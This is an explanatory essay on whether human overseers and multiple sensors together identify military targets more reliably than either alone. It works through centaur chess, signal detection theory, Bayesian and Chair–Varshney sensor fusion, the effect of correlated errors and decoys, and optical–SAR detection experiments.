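# Can several sensors and a human overseer identify targets more reliably than the human or the machine alone?

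## What does it mean for a human–machine team to be more reliable than either alone?

Human–machine teaming is the military practice of pairing people with automated systems that collect and analyse data and offer results for the people to act on. One of its main uses is target identification, which means deciding what a detected object or person is and whether it belongs to the class that armed forces may attack. The data may come from drones, satellites, radar, cameras on weapons or helmets, and intercepted radio signals. Software combines the data and presents an identification to a person, sometimes with a confidence score. The system is an aid, and the overseer is the person who can accept, reject or question its identification.

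Military users and developers often claim that a human overseer and a machine aid together identify targets more reliably than either alone. Much policy depends on this claim, because if it is true, a military can keep a person in the decision without losing accuracy. If it is false, commanders face the dilemma that Ryseff (2024) describes in *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams*. They must either let the machine act without human oversight or accept worse results than an adversary with fewer scruples.

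### From chess to combat

The usual argument starts from the different strengths of people and machines. In *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, a policy guide from two think tanks in London and Washington, Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024) argue that people do better on tasks that depend on context, and machines on tasks that need speed, precision, repetition or very large volumes of data. They write that combining the two can create teams that "outperform both humans and machines individually".

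Paul Scharre, a former US Army infantryman at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave human–machine teaming its best-known name, "centaur warfighting", after the mythical creature that is half human, half horse. His examples include the American counter-rocket, artillery and mortar system, a radar-directed gun that can engage incoming fire without human help. Doctrine still requires a person to authorise particular engagements, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, a critique of Scharre, note that he wants militaries to copy this arrangement wherever possible.

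Scharre took the model from chess. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov played a match in León, Spain, in which he and his opponent, Veselin Topalov, could each consult a chess program. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalls that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. With the programs, they drew 3–3. In 2005, the website Playchess.com ran a "freestyle" tournament open to any mixture of people and computers. Human–computer teams beat even the strongest computers playing alone, and two American amateurs with three computers won, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill in directing their programs to search positions deeply, and concluded that a good process could make up for weaker players. Defence writers took up this idea, which an article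 on War on the Rocks calls "Kasparov's Law".

Scharre (2015), in *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*, advised militaries to learn from this kind of chess. He argued that machines are "brittle" because they outperform people at narrow tasks but fail badly outside the conditions their programmers foresaw, whereas people adapt. Later that year Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, made human–machine teaming a centrepiece of the Pentagon's plan to keep its military edge. Scharre's press note *Human-Machine Combat Teaming* (2015) then went further, stating that mixed teams were the best in chess "and they will be the best in combat as well".

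The chess evidence is mixed even for those years. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a statistical re-analysis, used a later program, Stockfish 4, to grade 850 performances by freestyle teams from 2005 to 2008 against about as many by computers alone. The teams took 85 of the top 100 places when performances were ranked by how often the player chose the move Stockfish rated best, but they did slightly worse than the computers when ranked by the average size of their mistakes.

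Then the programs improved. According to *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, the person in a centaur team used to mostly choose which program to follow when programs gave conflicting advice, and a program now makes that choice. Scharre accepted in the U.S. Army War College's podcast *AI* (2023) that in chess the human "just gets in the way".

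The claim that survives is narrower than the slogan of 2015. A person and a machine together can outperform either alone for as long as the person contributes something the machine lacks, and in chess that period was short. It may last longer in war, because the rules of chess never change and both players see the whole board, while a real adversary hides, deceives and improvises, a difference Scharre also stresses. This is a reason to expect a human contribution, but only measurement can show whether it exists for a given identification task.

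### Who leads, and whether a machine can be a teammate

Sparrow and Henschke expect many future teams to be "minotaurs", in which machines direct people, like a bull's head on a human body. They point out that software has advanced faster than robotics, so it is easier to replace the person who decides than the person who loads the gun. In Amazon's warehouses, algorithms already determine what workers collect and from where. Sparrow and Henschke expect machines to take over identification, among other functions, because combining drone, satellite, video and signals data in near real time can be beyond human ability.

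Scharre replies that such a world is a warning, and that militaries can choose which decisions to keep for people. Sparrow doubts that formal authority will protect that choice. In the podcast he describes air combat, where people already rely on machines to rank threats, and predicts that "it will be a brave human being that overrides the machine". He has in mind automation bias, which is accepting an aid's output when other available evidence contradicts it.

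An overseer who always follows the aid's identifications repeats all of its mistakes, so the pair is exactly as reliable as the aid alone, even if regulations formally put the human in charge.

Other critics object to the word "team". The preface to *What, Why and When?* (Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto, 2024), a study for the Swiss defence department's technology centre, notes that a team usually means people who share a goal and feel solidarity. It raises the question of whether "interaction" or "use" would better describe what happens between a soldier and a machine, which may be only an instrument, however capable. Kaushal and colleagues defend the distinction between a teamed machine and a tool. An artillery piece does what its operator predicts, but a drone that classifies objects by itself produces information that changes what its operator does next, and the operator's orders then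 change what the drone does.

That description is fair, but it shows only that the aid and the overseer influence each other, not that they share a goal. The claim about reliability doesn't require a shared goal, or even the word "team". It means that a procedure combining the aid's output with the overseer's judgement makes fewer errors than either would alone. The word "team" does harm when it leads people to expect from the aid what a good colleague would provide, such as a warning that the situation is unfamiliar.

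### What there is to identify

"Finding a target" can mean detecting, classifying or identifying it. Detecting means establishing that something is there, such as a radar return or a warm spot in a field. Classifying means assigning it to a broad kind, such as a tracked vehicle. Identifying means determining what it is and whether it may be attacked, for instance an enemy tank that is still in use. Each step has its own error rates, so a figure for one is not evidence about the others. A system that detects 90% of the vehicles in a valley may be far worse at telling whose they are.

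Identifying a target involves determining both what type of object it is and whose it is. The type can often be recognized from appearance, because a tank, for example, has a turret, tracks, a heat pattern and a radar signature that few civilian objects share. Sparrow and Henschke argue that all enemy tanks, submarines or fighter aircraft in a particular area or engagement may well be legitimate targets, and that existing software can distinguish them from civilian objects. This is plausible, but knowing the type does not establish who owns the object, because Russia and Ukraine both field the T-72 tank and each has captured vehicles from the other.

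A person's legal status is harder to see. The principle of distinction in the law of armed conflict requires combatants to "not make civilians the object of attack", and status under that law depends on conduct and circumstances as well as appearance. Civilians lose protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and soldiers gain it when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. A man with a rifle may be a fighter, a farmer guarding animals or a soldier about to surrender, and a single image may fit all three descriptions equally well.

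Critics of autonomous weapons have emphasized this difficulty. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that these critics define such weapons too broadly and overlook how militaries develop and deploy them. Restricting a system to targets such as warships removes much of the difficulty, because the type of such a target nearly settles its status, but success with these targets carries over poorly to people on foot.

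The distinction also limits what extra sensors can do. A thermal camera and a radar can both help establish whether a shape is a tank, but ten cameras trained on the man with the rifle may agree about the rifle and add nothing about his intentions. Defenders of teaming leave the judgment of intentions to the overseer, who is supposed to supply context, but an overseer who sees only the software's processed picture has little context to supply.

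### Measuring an identification

Suppose a sensor with labeling software examines 1,000 vehicles, 50 of which are targets. The base rate, the share of examined vehicles that are targets, is 5%. The sensor correctly labels 90% of the targets as targets (its hit rate) and wrongly labels 10% of the non-targets as targets (its false alarm rate).

The sensor therefore labels 45 of the 50 targets correctly and misses 5. It also labels 95 of the 950 other vehicles as targets. So although it labels 90% of all vehicles correctly, only 45 of its 140 "target" labels, or 32%, are right. This share is called the positive predictive value, and it is the figure that matters most to whoever is inside a vehicle labeled a target.

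The gap comes from the base rate. If 500 of the 1,000 vehicles were targets, the same sensor would correctly flag 450 of them and wrongly flag 50 other vehicles, so 90% of the vehicles it flagged would be targets. A trial on a range where half of the objects are targets can therefore give an accurate figure that is much too high for a road full of civilian traffic.

Hit rate and false alarm rate also depend on how ready the judge is to say "target". Signal detection theory, the standard statistical account of such judgements, separates that readiness from the ability to tell the two classes apart. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, set out the usual version. Every case gives the judge some strength of evidence. The values for targets and for non-targets form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and the judge says "target"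 whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off, the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the curves in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.10) is −1.28. The sensor's d′ is 2.56, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 5 is close to perfect. The criterion has its own measure:

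c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The sensor's c is 0, which means it has no bias toward either answer. A positive c means the judge is reluctant to say "target", and a negative c means the judge is quick to say it.

Suppose an engineer now raises the sensor's criterion until only 1% of non-targets pass it. With d′ still at 2.56, the hit rate falls to 59%. The sensor finds about 30 of the 50 targets and makes about 10 false calls, so roughly three-quarters of its calls are right, up from a third. It is more cautious but no better at telling targets from other vehicles, and it now misses 20 targets instead of 5.

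### Better than the human, or better than both

A human–machine team achieves augmentation if it does better than the human alone, and synergy, which many papers call complementarity, if it also does better than the machine alone. Centaur warfighting is supposed to achieve synergy. A trial in which operators improve when given an aid demonstrates only augmentation.

Suppose the sensor's overseer, working alone on the same 1,000 vehicles, has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20%. The overseer finds 40 targets, makes 190 false calls and gets 80% of the vehicles right, against 90% for the sensor. When the two work together, they keep any answer they agree on. When they disagree, the overseer sides with the sensor 60% of the time, with no particular skill in choosing when. The team's hit rate is then 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 80% = 86%, and the same calculation gives a false alarm rate of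 14%. The team finds 43 targets, makes 133 false calls and gets 86% of the vehicles right.

The team scores six percentage points higher than the overseer alone but four points lower than the aid alone, so it shows augmentation but not synergy. A military that compared only operators with and without the system would report a success. If it also tested the system by itself, it would find that adding the human had made the results worse. Ryseff says that human instincts about working with AI often lead to teams that do worse than the AI alone. Bartlett and McCarley use a benchmark called "best decides", in which the overseer knows whether the human or the aid is the better judge and always goes with that one. This requires no blending of evidence, yet they note that people with aids often fall short of it.

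### What "reliable" can mean

So far the team's score has been overall accuracy, the share of all vehicles it identifies correctly. This is a poor measure when targets are rare. A device that labeled every vehicle a non-target would classify 950 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, so its accuracy of 95% would be higher than the sensor's even though it found no targets. A reliable system may instead mean one that makes few false identifications, which protects civilians and friendly troops, or one that misses few targets, which protects the people those targets would have attacked.

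A team can improve one measure of reliability and worsen another. Suppose the overseer checks only the sensor's 140 "target" calls and can veto each one. Suppose also that the overseer judges these vehicles as accurately as any others, which is a generous assumption because a vehicle that misleads the sensor may well mislead a person too. The overseer then confirms 36 of the 45 true targets and wrongly confirms 19 of the 95 false ones.

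| Out of 1,000 vehicles, 50 of them targets | Targets found | Targets missed | False calls | "Target" calls that are right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer alone | 40 | 10 | 190 | 17% | 80% |
| Sensor alone | 45 | 5 | 95 | 32% | 90% |
| Team, overseer sides with sensor in 60% of disagreements | 43 | 7 | 133 | 24% | 86% |
| Team, overseer can veto the sensor's calls | 36 | 14 | 19 | 65% | 96.7% |

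The team with a veto makes fewer false calls and is more accurate than either member alone, but it misses more targets than either. An air-defence crew and a unit searching a town for armed vehicles could draw opposite conclusions from the last row about whether the team is more reliable, and both be right.

The veto also succeeds partly by making the team more cautious. The team's d′ is 2.64, hardly above the sensor's 2.56. If the engineer raised the sensor's criterion until it also made 19 false calls, the sensor alone would still find about 35 targets, one fewer than the team. Comparing a team with a machine at a single fixed setting can therefore credit the human with a gain that a stricter machine setting would have produced.

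"Reliable" can also mean steady, which is the sense Scharre's argument about brittle machines depends on. Suppose snow cuts the sensor's hit rate to 60% and raises its false alarm rate to 40%, while the overseer stays at 80% and 20%. The sensor's accuracy drops from 90% to 60%. The team in which the overseer sides with the sensor six times in ten drops only from 86% to 68%, so it is steadier than the sensor. Yet the sensor alone is more accurate than the team in clear weather, and the overseer alone is more accurate in snow, because a team with a fixed rate of deference always has an accuracy between those of its two members.

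To do better than either alone, the overseer has to follow the sensor in clear conditions and ignore it in snow. If a third of the vehicles appear in snow, the sensor and the overseer each average 80% alone, and an overseer who switches correctly averages 87%. The seven points of synergy come entirely from recognising when it is snowing. Scharre wrote in 2015 that operators must understand the situations in which an autonomous system is likely to fail.

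## How much does agreement between sensors add to an identification?

In the 1,000-vehicle example, only 32% of the sensor's "target" labels are correct. The usual remedy is corroboration, in which a second source supports the identification and its errors are at least partly independent of the first's. A commander will trust a "target" label more if a camera and a radar both give it than if only one does. How much more the commander should trust it depends on how accurate each sensor is and how often the two make the same mistake.

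### What one report is worth

Statisticians measure the weight of a sensor's report by its likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which the sensor gives that report for targets divided by the rate at which it gives it for non-targets. The sensor in the example reports "target" for 90% of targets and 10% of non-targets, so a "target" report has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, and a "non-target" report has a ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or one-ninth.

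Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

With 50 targets among 1,000 vehicles, the odds that any one vehicle is a target start at 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. A "target" label raises the odds to 9 to 19, or 32% (9 in 28), the same figure that counting the labels gave. A "non-target" label lowers them to 1 to 171, or about 0.6%, which matches the 5 missed targets among the 860 vehicles with that label.

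The sensor determines the likelihood ratio but not the starting odds, which depend on the place. So if developers tune software on a range where half of the vehicles are targets, the "90%" it displays beside a label will be almost three times the true probability in this example.

### Two sensors with independent errors

Suppose the original sensor is a camera, and a military adds an equally good radar, with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%. Suppose also that their errors are independent. The radar is then no more likely to raise a false alarm on a non-target vehicle that misled the camera than on any other non-target, and no more likely to miss a target that the camera missed than any other target.

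Independence allows the likelihood ratios to multiply. Two "target" labels are worth 9 × 9 = 81, so the odds become 81 to 19, or 81%. The full count looks like this:

| Camera and radar labels | Targets, out of 50 | Non-targets, out of 950 | Share that are targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "target" | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% |
| One "target", one "non-target" | 9 | 171 | 5% |
| Both "non-target" | 0.5 | 769.5 | under 0.1% |

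A system can combine these labels in two simple ways. If it calls a vehicle a target only when both sensors do, it has a hit rate of 81% and a false alarm rate of 1%, and, coincidentally, 81% of its "target" calls are correct. If it calls a vehicle a target when either sensor does, the hit rate rises to 99% and the false alarm rate to 19%, and only about 22% of its "target" calls are correct.

The "both" rule cuts false calls from 95 to about 10 and raises missed targets from 5 to about 10. This is partly the effect of a stricter criterion, which a single sensor could also use. But when false calls are limited to 1% of non-targets, the camera alone finds 59% of the targets and the two sensors together find 81%. The extra 22 points come from the second sensor's information.

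Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987), in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems*, proved that two equally good sensors with fixed settings, sending only yes or no, cannot find more targets together than one finds alone when their combined false alarm rate is held to that of one sensor. To get back to a 10% false alarm rate in the example, the system must accept every agreed "target" label and a random half of the conflicting ones. Its hit rate is then 81% + 9% = 90%, the same as the camera alone.

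A third sensor removes the limit. If it is independent of the other two and has the same error rates, and the system calls a vehicle a target when at least two of the three sensors label it one, the hit rate is 97.2% and the false alarm rate is 2.8%. The system then finds about 49 of the 50 targets and makes about 27 false calls, which beats the camera alone on both counts. Two sensors can also beat the camera alone if engineers can change the sensors' settings. If each sensor is strict enough to have a false alarm rate of about 5%, accepting a "target" label from either one gives a hit rate of 97% and a false alarm rate of 10%.

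A yes-or-no label also discards information, because a vehicle that barely passes the criterion gets the same label as an unmistakable tank. Thomopoulos and colleagues calculated the loss for four sensors, each with a 95% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate. Requiring at least two "target" labels gave a hit rate of 99.95% and a false alarm rate of 1.4%. Combining the sensors' raw measurements gave 99.98% and 0.1%, so pooling only the labels produced 14 times as many false alarms. In the vehicle example, pooling the raw evidence from the camera and the radar would find 90% of the targets at a 1% false alarm rate, compared with 81% from pooling the labels.

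Engineers accept this loss because a one-bit report needs little bandwidth and power. Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks*, a survey of methods for combining sensor reports, find that richer reports help most when signals are weak or fading. As an intermediate option, each sensor can send a few bits that express its confidence.

### Weighting sensors of different quality

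Counting votes makes sense only when the sensors are equally good. Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, derived the best way to combine yes/no reports from sensors that differ. Let h be a sensor's hit rate and f its false alarm rate. Each report adds a number to a score:

"target" adds ln(h ÷ f)

"non-target" adds ln((1 − h) ÷ (1 − f)), which is negative for any useful sensor

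These numbers are the natural logarithms of the likelihood ratios, so adding them is the same as multiplying the ratios. The system makes the fewest errors overall if it calls the vehicle a target when the score exceeds the logarithm of the odds against a target, which is ln(19) = 2.94 in the example.

The camera's "target" label adds 2.20, which is not enough, because a vehicle with one such label is still more likely to be a non-target. If the radar also labels it a target, the total is 4.39, which is enough. A commander who considers false calls worse than misses can set a higher threshold. For instance, requiring a 95% probability that the vehicle is a target raises the threshold to 5.89. The camera and radar together fall short of that, but three such sensors in agreement exceed it, with a total of 6.59.

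A thermal imager might find only 60% of targets but have a false alarm rate of 1%. Its "target" report would then add 4.09, nearly twice as much as the camera's, and its "non-target" report would subtract only 0.91. A majority vote would give the two reports equal weight, whereas the Chair–Varshney rule gives the imager's rare alarms a lot of weight and its "non-target" reports very little. The same calculation can include a person's judgement. *Human-machine teaming for effective estimation and path planning* (McCourt, Mehta and colleagues, 2016) proposes combining yes/no decisions from a human and a machine in this way and acting when the resulting probability passes a threshold.

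Abdelkader and colleagues state that the rule is optimal only if the sensors' errors are independent within each class and the system has the right values of h and f. The system often lacks the right values in practice. In the snow of the earlier example, the camera's hit rate falls to 60% and its false alarm rate rises to 40%, so its "target" label should add only 0.41. If the radar deteriorates equally and the system still uses clear-weather weights, it will report an 81% probability that a vehicle is a target whenever both sensors label it one, although the true probability is 11%.

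Communication faults have a similar effect. Abdelkader and colleagues give a correction for links that sometimes flip a yes to a no or a no to a yes. If 5% of the reports in the vehicle example are flipped, the likelihood ratio of a received "target" label falls from 9 to about 6, and the share of "target" calls that are correct under the "both" rule falls from 81% to 67%.

One proposed solution is to estimate the error rates during use. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* does this without the true answers, by counting how often each sensor matches the combined decision of the others. This works if the others are usually right. But if several sensors make the same error, the procedure treats it as the truth and reduces the weight of the one sensor that was correct.

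### When sensors repeat each other's mistakes

The most important assumption behind all these figures is that the sensors make errors independently. Suppose the radar still has a 10% false alarm rate overall but repeats half of the camera's false alarms. Of the 95 non-targets that the camera labels as targets, the radar also labels 47 or 48 as targets, instead of 9 or 10. The "both" rule still finds 40.5 targets, but the share of its identifications that are correct falls from 81% to 46%.

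Once the camera has labeled a vehicle a target, the radar confirms the label for 90% of true targets and 50% of false ones. Its confirmation therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.8, compared with 9 if the two sensors' errors were independent.

| Share of the camera's false alarms that the radar repeats | False calls under the "both" rule | "Target" calls that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 9.5 | 81% |
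| 20% | 19 | 68% |
| 50% | 47.5 | 46% |
| 100% | 95 | 30% |

In the last row, the result is slightly worse than the camera's own 32% because the radar removes no false alarms and fails to confirm some true targets.

Sensors that often agree are not necessarily right, because they may share errors. If their errors are independent, the camera and the radar give the same label to 82% of the vehicles. If the radar repeats half of the camera's false alarms, they give the same label to 90%, but their agreed "target" labels are much less likely to be right. Similarly, Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, compared experts' forecasts with what later happened and found that agreement among experts did not predict how well the panel performed.

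Shared misses weaken the "either" rule in the same way. If the radar misses half of the five targets that the camera misses, accepting a label from either sensor finds 95% of the targets instead of 99%.

Small dependencies matter too, because the "both" rule relies on joint false alarms being very rare. *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (2024) reports an attempt to build classifiers with nearly independent errors by giving them separate training data and separate features. It measures error correlation as the rate at which two classifiers are right together, minus the rate expected if their errors were independent. The values were on the order of 0.01, compared with 0.24 for two identical classifiers with 60% accuracy, so designers can reduce shared error on purpose. But in the vehicle example, an excess of 0.01 would double the joint false alarms from 1% to 2% of non-targets, and the share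 of correct calls would fall from 81% to 68%.

### The limit on many similar sensors

Adding more sensors of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied sources that each estimate the same quantity with some error. They showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. If k sources are equally good and every pair has the same error correlation ρ (rho), that number is:

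k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

The formula comes from averaging. If each source has an error variance of σ², the average of k independent sources has a variance of σ² ÷ k. If the sources' errors have a correlation of ρ, that variance is multiplied by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, because the error that the sources share doesn't cancel out. The formula, k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ), gives the number of independent sources whose average would have the same variance. As k grows, this number approaches 1 ÷ ρ and never exceeds it.

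| Number of sources | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, call the result surprising, because an extra correlated expert usually adds very little. The gain levels off in the same way wherever people count correlated confirmations. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), which concerns false positives in science done with generative AI, points out that at a correlation of 0.1, 100 trials and 1,000 trials are both equivalent to about ten independent ones.

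For sensors, sensitivity (d′) grows with the square root of the number of independent equivalents. The camera alone has a d′ of 2.56 and finds 59% of the targets at a 1% false alarm rate. Adding a sensor whose evidence has a correlation of 0.5 with the camera's raises d′ to 2.96 and the hit rate to 74%. Adding more such sensors cannot raise the hit rate above 90%, which two independent sensors reach by pooling their raw evidence.

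The ρ in this formula describes errors in graded measurements, not the share of false alarms that two sensors repeat, which can be high even when ρ is moderate. The formula also assumes that all sensors are equally good and all pairs equally correlated, so sensors of unequal quality need a different one. *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) extends the Chair–Varshney rule to yes/no reports with shared errors, but it needs the correlations for every pair, trio and larger group of sensors. For five sensors, that means 26 correlations among targets and another 26 among non-targets. Few militaries will have enough confirmed cases to estimate them, especially for rare targets. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* explains that errors in estimating skill and correlation can make the combined forecast worse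 than one from a simple method. A cautious designer might therefore assume a high correlation unless tests show otherwise.

### Why sensors share errors

Sensors share some errors because they respond to the same physical feature. A daylight camera and a thermal camera both record a vehicle's outline, so a tracked excavator may cause errors in both. An imaging radar, which sends out microwaves and records the echoes, responds to other properties and is more likely to fail on different vehicles. Human judges rely on cues, or pieces of information, much as sensors rely on physical features. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, modelled mathematically why expert judges agree and found that correlation between the cues was central.

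None of these sensors can show which side owns a vehicle. A captured T-72 produces the same image whoever is driving it, so sensors that make independent errors about its type can still make the same error about its owner.

Software can create shared errors even when the hardware differs. If two developers train classifiers on the same collection of images, both classifiers inherit its gaps and wrong labels. If no image shows a particular civilian truck, both may mistake it for a military one. Feeds that draw on one database can also share errors. Suppose the map on the operator's screen, the targeting software and the analyst's file all take their description of a building from an outdated entry that lists it as a barracks. The three matching descriptions are then only one piece of evidence.

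Copied reports are the extreme case because they add no new evidence. An intelligence summary may repeat a drone crew's identification, and a second headquarters may receive both and count them as two sources. *Combining Overlapping Information* studies how a decision maker should combine opinions that depend on each other because the experts share information. In the vehicle example, if the camera's "target" label reaches a fusion program by three routes and the program treats them as independent, it calculates odds of 729 to 19, a probability of 97%, when the correct probability is still 32%.

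In *Towards Robust Optical-SAR Object Detection under Missing Modalities*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe detectors that fill in a missing radar or optical image by generating it from the one that is available. They warn that such systems often give the generated regions as much weight as real ones. The generated image may help the software run, but it cannot corroborate the image it was made from.

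A different failure occurs when the sensors point at different objects. The camera may record a bus while the radar, a few seconds later or a few metres off, records the tank next to it. The radar's "target" label is then correct for the tank but is no evidence about the bus. If the neighbouring vehicles are mostly civilian, these mix-ups mainly make the system miss real targets. Near a military column they cause false confirmations, because the radar gives a "target" label about 90% of the time, whatever vehicle the camera recorded.

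Finally, an adversary can deliberately cause shared errors. A false alarm rate from tests on ordinary civilian vehicles doesn't apply to a decoy built to trigger the same labels as a real target. If 50 of the 950 non-targets were decoys that triggered each sensor as often as real targets do, only 45% of the objects identified as targets under the "both" rule would be real targets. A sensor that works on a different physical principle helps to the extent that the decoy fails to imitate what that sensor measures. Adversaries can learn which sensors a military uses and build decoys to fool them, so tests without decoys may overstate how much agreement adds.

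### Measurements with a missing or degraded sensor

Recent experiments combine optical satellite images with images from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which works at night and through cloud. They show how much fusion adds and how much it depends on both sensors working. The objects belong to fixed categories such as oil tanks, so the results cover detection and type, not ownership or legal status, and none of the experiments tested a weapon.

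*M4-SAR* (2025) introduced a large set of paired optical and radar images and compared detectors that used one sensor with detectors that used both. Radar alone was much less accurate than optical images alone, yet every fusion method beat its single-sensor baselines, so the radar added something that the optical images lacked.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Aligned Contribution Routing for Robust Optical–SAR Object Detection*, used the same collection of 112,174 image pairs to test what happens when one sensor drops out. They measured performance by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that averages the share of correct detections over strict and lenient criteria and over the object categories. Their strongest basic detector, called CFT, gave these results:

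| Training of the CFT detector | Both images | Radar only | Optical only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete pairs only | 87.6 | 17.9 | 35.3 |
| One image blanked in 40% of training cases | 74.6 | 22.4 | 42.8 |
| Same blanking, plus a "router" | 87.8 | 31.7 | 57.3 |

The first row shows how badly a system can fail if its designers assume that both sensors will always work. It does not mean that radar adds 52 points to optical images, because Zhang and colleagues blanked one input of a detector built for two. A detector trained on optical images alone would do better than 35.3. Training with blanked images made the detector less fragile but lowered its score by 13 points when both images were present. The router, a small addition to the network that adjusts how much each image contributes before the detector mixes them, recovered those points and improved the results with one image missing.

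On a second collection, which contains only oil tanks, the best version of the same detector scored 97.6 with both images, 97.1 with optical images alone and 79.2 with radar alone. Radar added only half a point when the optical images were good, but it allowed the detector to score 79.2 when they were missing. A second sensor can therefore look almost useless in a test under clear conditions and essential in a test where the first sensor often fails.

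Partial degradation is harder to handle than a missing image, because the system still receives what looks like data. When Zhang and colleagues added artificial cloud to the optical images of the larger collection, CFT scored 65.2 without the router and 77.6 with it. In simulated low light or haze the scores were 71.4 and 79.0, and with added noise in the radar images they were 74.8 and 80.6. These faults were simulated, and real weather may affect the images differently.

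### What to do when sensors conflict

In the example, when the camera labels a vehicle a target and the radar labels it a non-target, the chance that it is a target is 5%, though many people would guess about half. The two likelihood ratios, 9 and one-ninth, cancel out and leave the base rate. Of the 180 vehicles with conflicting labels, only 9 are targets. So a system with no further evidence should not call such a vehicle a target. It should show the operator the conflict as well as the 5%, because the conflict is a reason to look again, and the same 5% applies to a vehicle that no sensor has examined.

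The system should first check whether the "non-target" label is evidence at all. A camera that records only cloud will report "non-target" whether it is pointed at a tank or a bus, so its report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should have no weight. If the software treats it as a normal "non-target" label, the report will cancel a correct "target" label from the radar. Abdelkader and colleagues describe a system in which a sensor sends nothing when its evidence falls in an uncertain range, which saves energy with little loss of performance. The receiving system must then determine whether a silent sensor is uncertain or broken.

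The two sensors may also be looking at different things. Zhang and colleagues tested this by shifting the radar images sideways relative to the optical ones. Each image still looked normal by itself, so checking the quality of single images would not have revealed the problem. A shift of 16 pixels reduced the score of a simple detector from 58.2 to 43.2. With a router, the score fell less, from 64.1 to 53.8, and the router halved the radar's average contribution. Zhang and colleagues caution that the router's weights are not estimates of how reliable a sensor is.

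Down-weighting is worthwhile because combining sensors can make an identification worse. Across three detectors trained with blanked images, Zhang and colleagues found that 21–29% of image pairs gave a larger error with both images than with the better of the two alone. Routers reduced this to 13–17%. The comparison somewhat disadvantages fusion because it picks the better image after the fact, which a system in the field can't do.

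An operator can also monitor the overall rate of conflict without knowing which vehicles were really targets. If the camera and radar both have 90% hit rates and 10% false alarm rates, and their errors are independent, they should conflict on 18% of vehicles whatever the base rate. In the snow example the rate would be 48%, so a sudden rise suggests that a sensor has deteriorated or that the two no longer point at the same objects. A rate well below 18% suggests that the sensors share errors or that one feed is copying the other.

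For the conflicts that remain, the best step is usually to get new evidence from a source that doesn't share either sensor's errors. Sending a third independent sensor, again with rates of 90% and 10%, to the 180 disputed vehicles would find 8 of the 9 remaining targets and add 17 false calls. This gives the same result as having three sensors examine all 1,000 vehicles and following the majority. Overall, 65% of the system's "target" calls would be correct, but the figure is 81% where the camera and the radar agreed from the start and only 32% where the third sensor settled a dispute. An overseer who sees the same "target" label on both groups cannot tell which calls need closer review.

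## When can a human and a machine together beat the better of the two?

Statistically, an overseer who looks at a vehicle and forms an opinion is one more imperfect sensor, so shared errors matter as much here as they did between the camera and the radar. But those two sensors were equally accurate, while a human and a machine rarely are, and a much weaker partner can make the pair less accurate than its better member alone.

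Suppose a machine identifies vehicles with a d′ of 2 and a human with a d′ of 1, targets and non-targets are equally common, and neither the machine nor the human favors one answer. Alone, the machine gets 84% of vehicles right and the human 69%. The pair achieves synergy only if it gets more than 84% right.

### The best possible combination

Both members have some strength of evidence about each vehicle, which we can measure in standard deviations. Let d₁ and d₂ be their sensitivities and ρ the correlation between their evidence for vehicles of the same class. A positive ρ means that a bus that looks unusually like a target to the machine also tends to look like one to the human. The highest sensitivity the pair can reach is then:

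d′² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

This comes from adding the two members' evidence with weights w₁ and w₂. On average, the total is higher for targets than for non-targets by w₁d₁ + w₂d₂, and its variance is w₁² + w₂² + 2ρw₁w₂. The pair's d′ is the average difference divided by the square root of the variance, and it is largest when w₁ and w₂ are in the ratio d₁ − ρd₂ to d₂ − ρd₁.

If the evidence is independent (ρ = 0), each member's ideal weight is its own d′, so the machine's evidence counts twice as much as the human's. With these weights, the pair's d′ is √(4 + 1) = 2.24, and it gets 87% of vehicles right, less than three points more than the machine alone (84%). Equal weights give a d′ of (2 + 1) ÷ √2 = 2.12 and a score of 86%. Replacing the human with a second member as good as the machine would raise the score to 92%.

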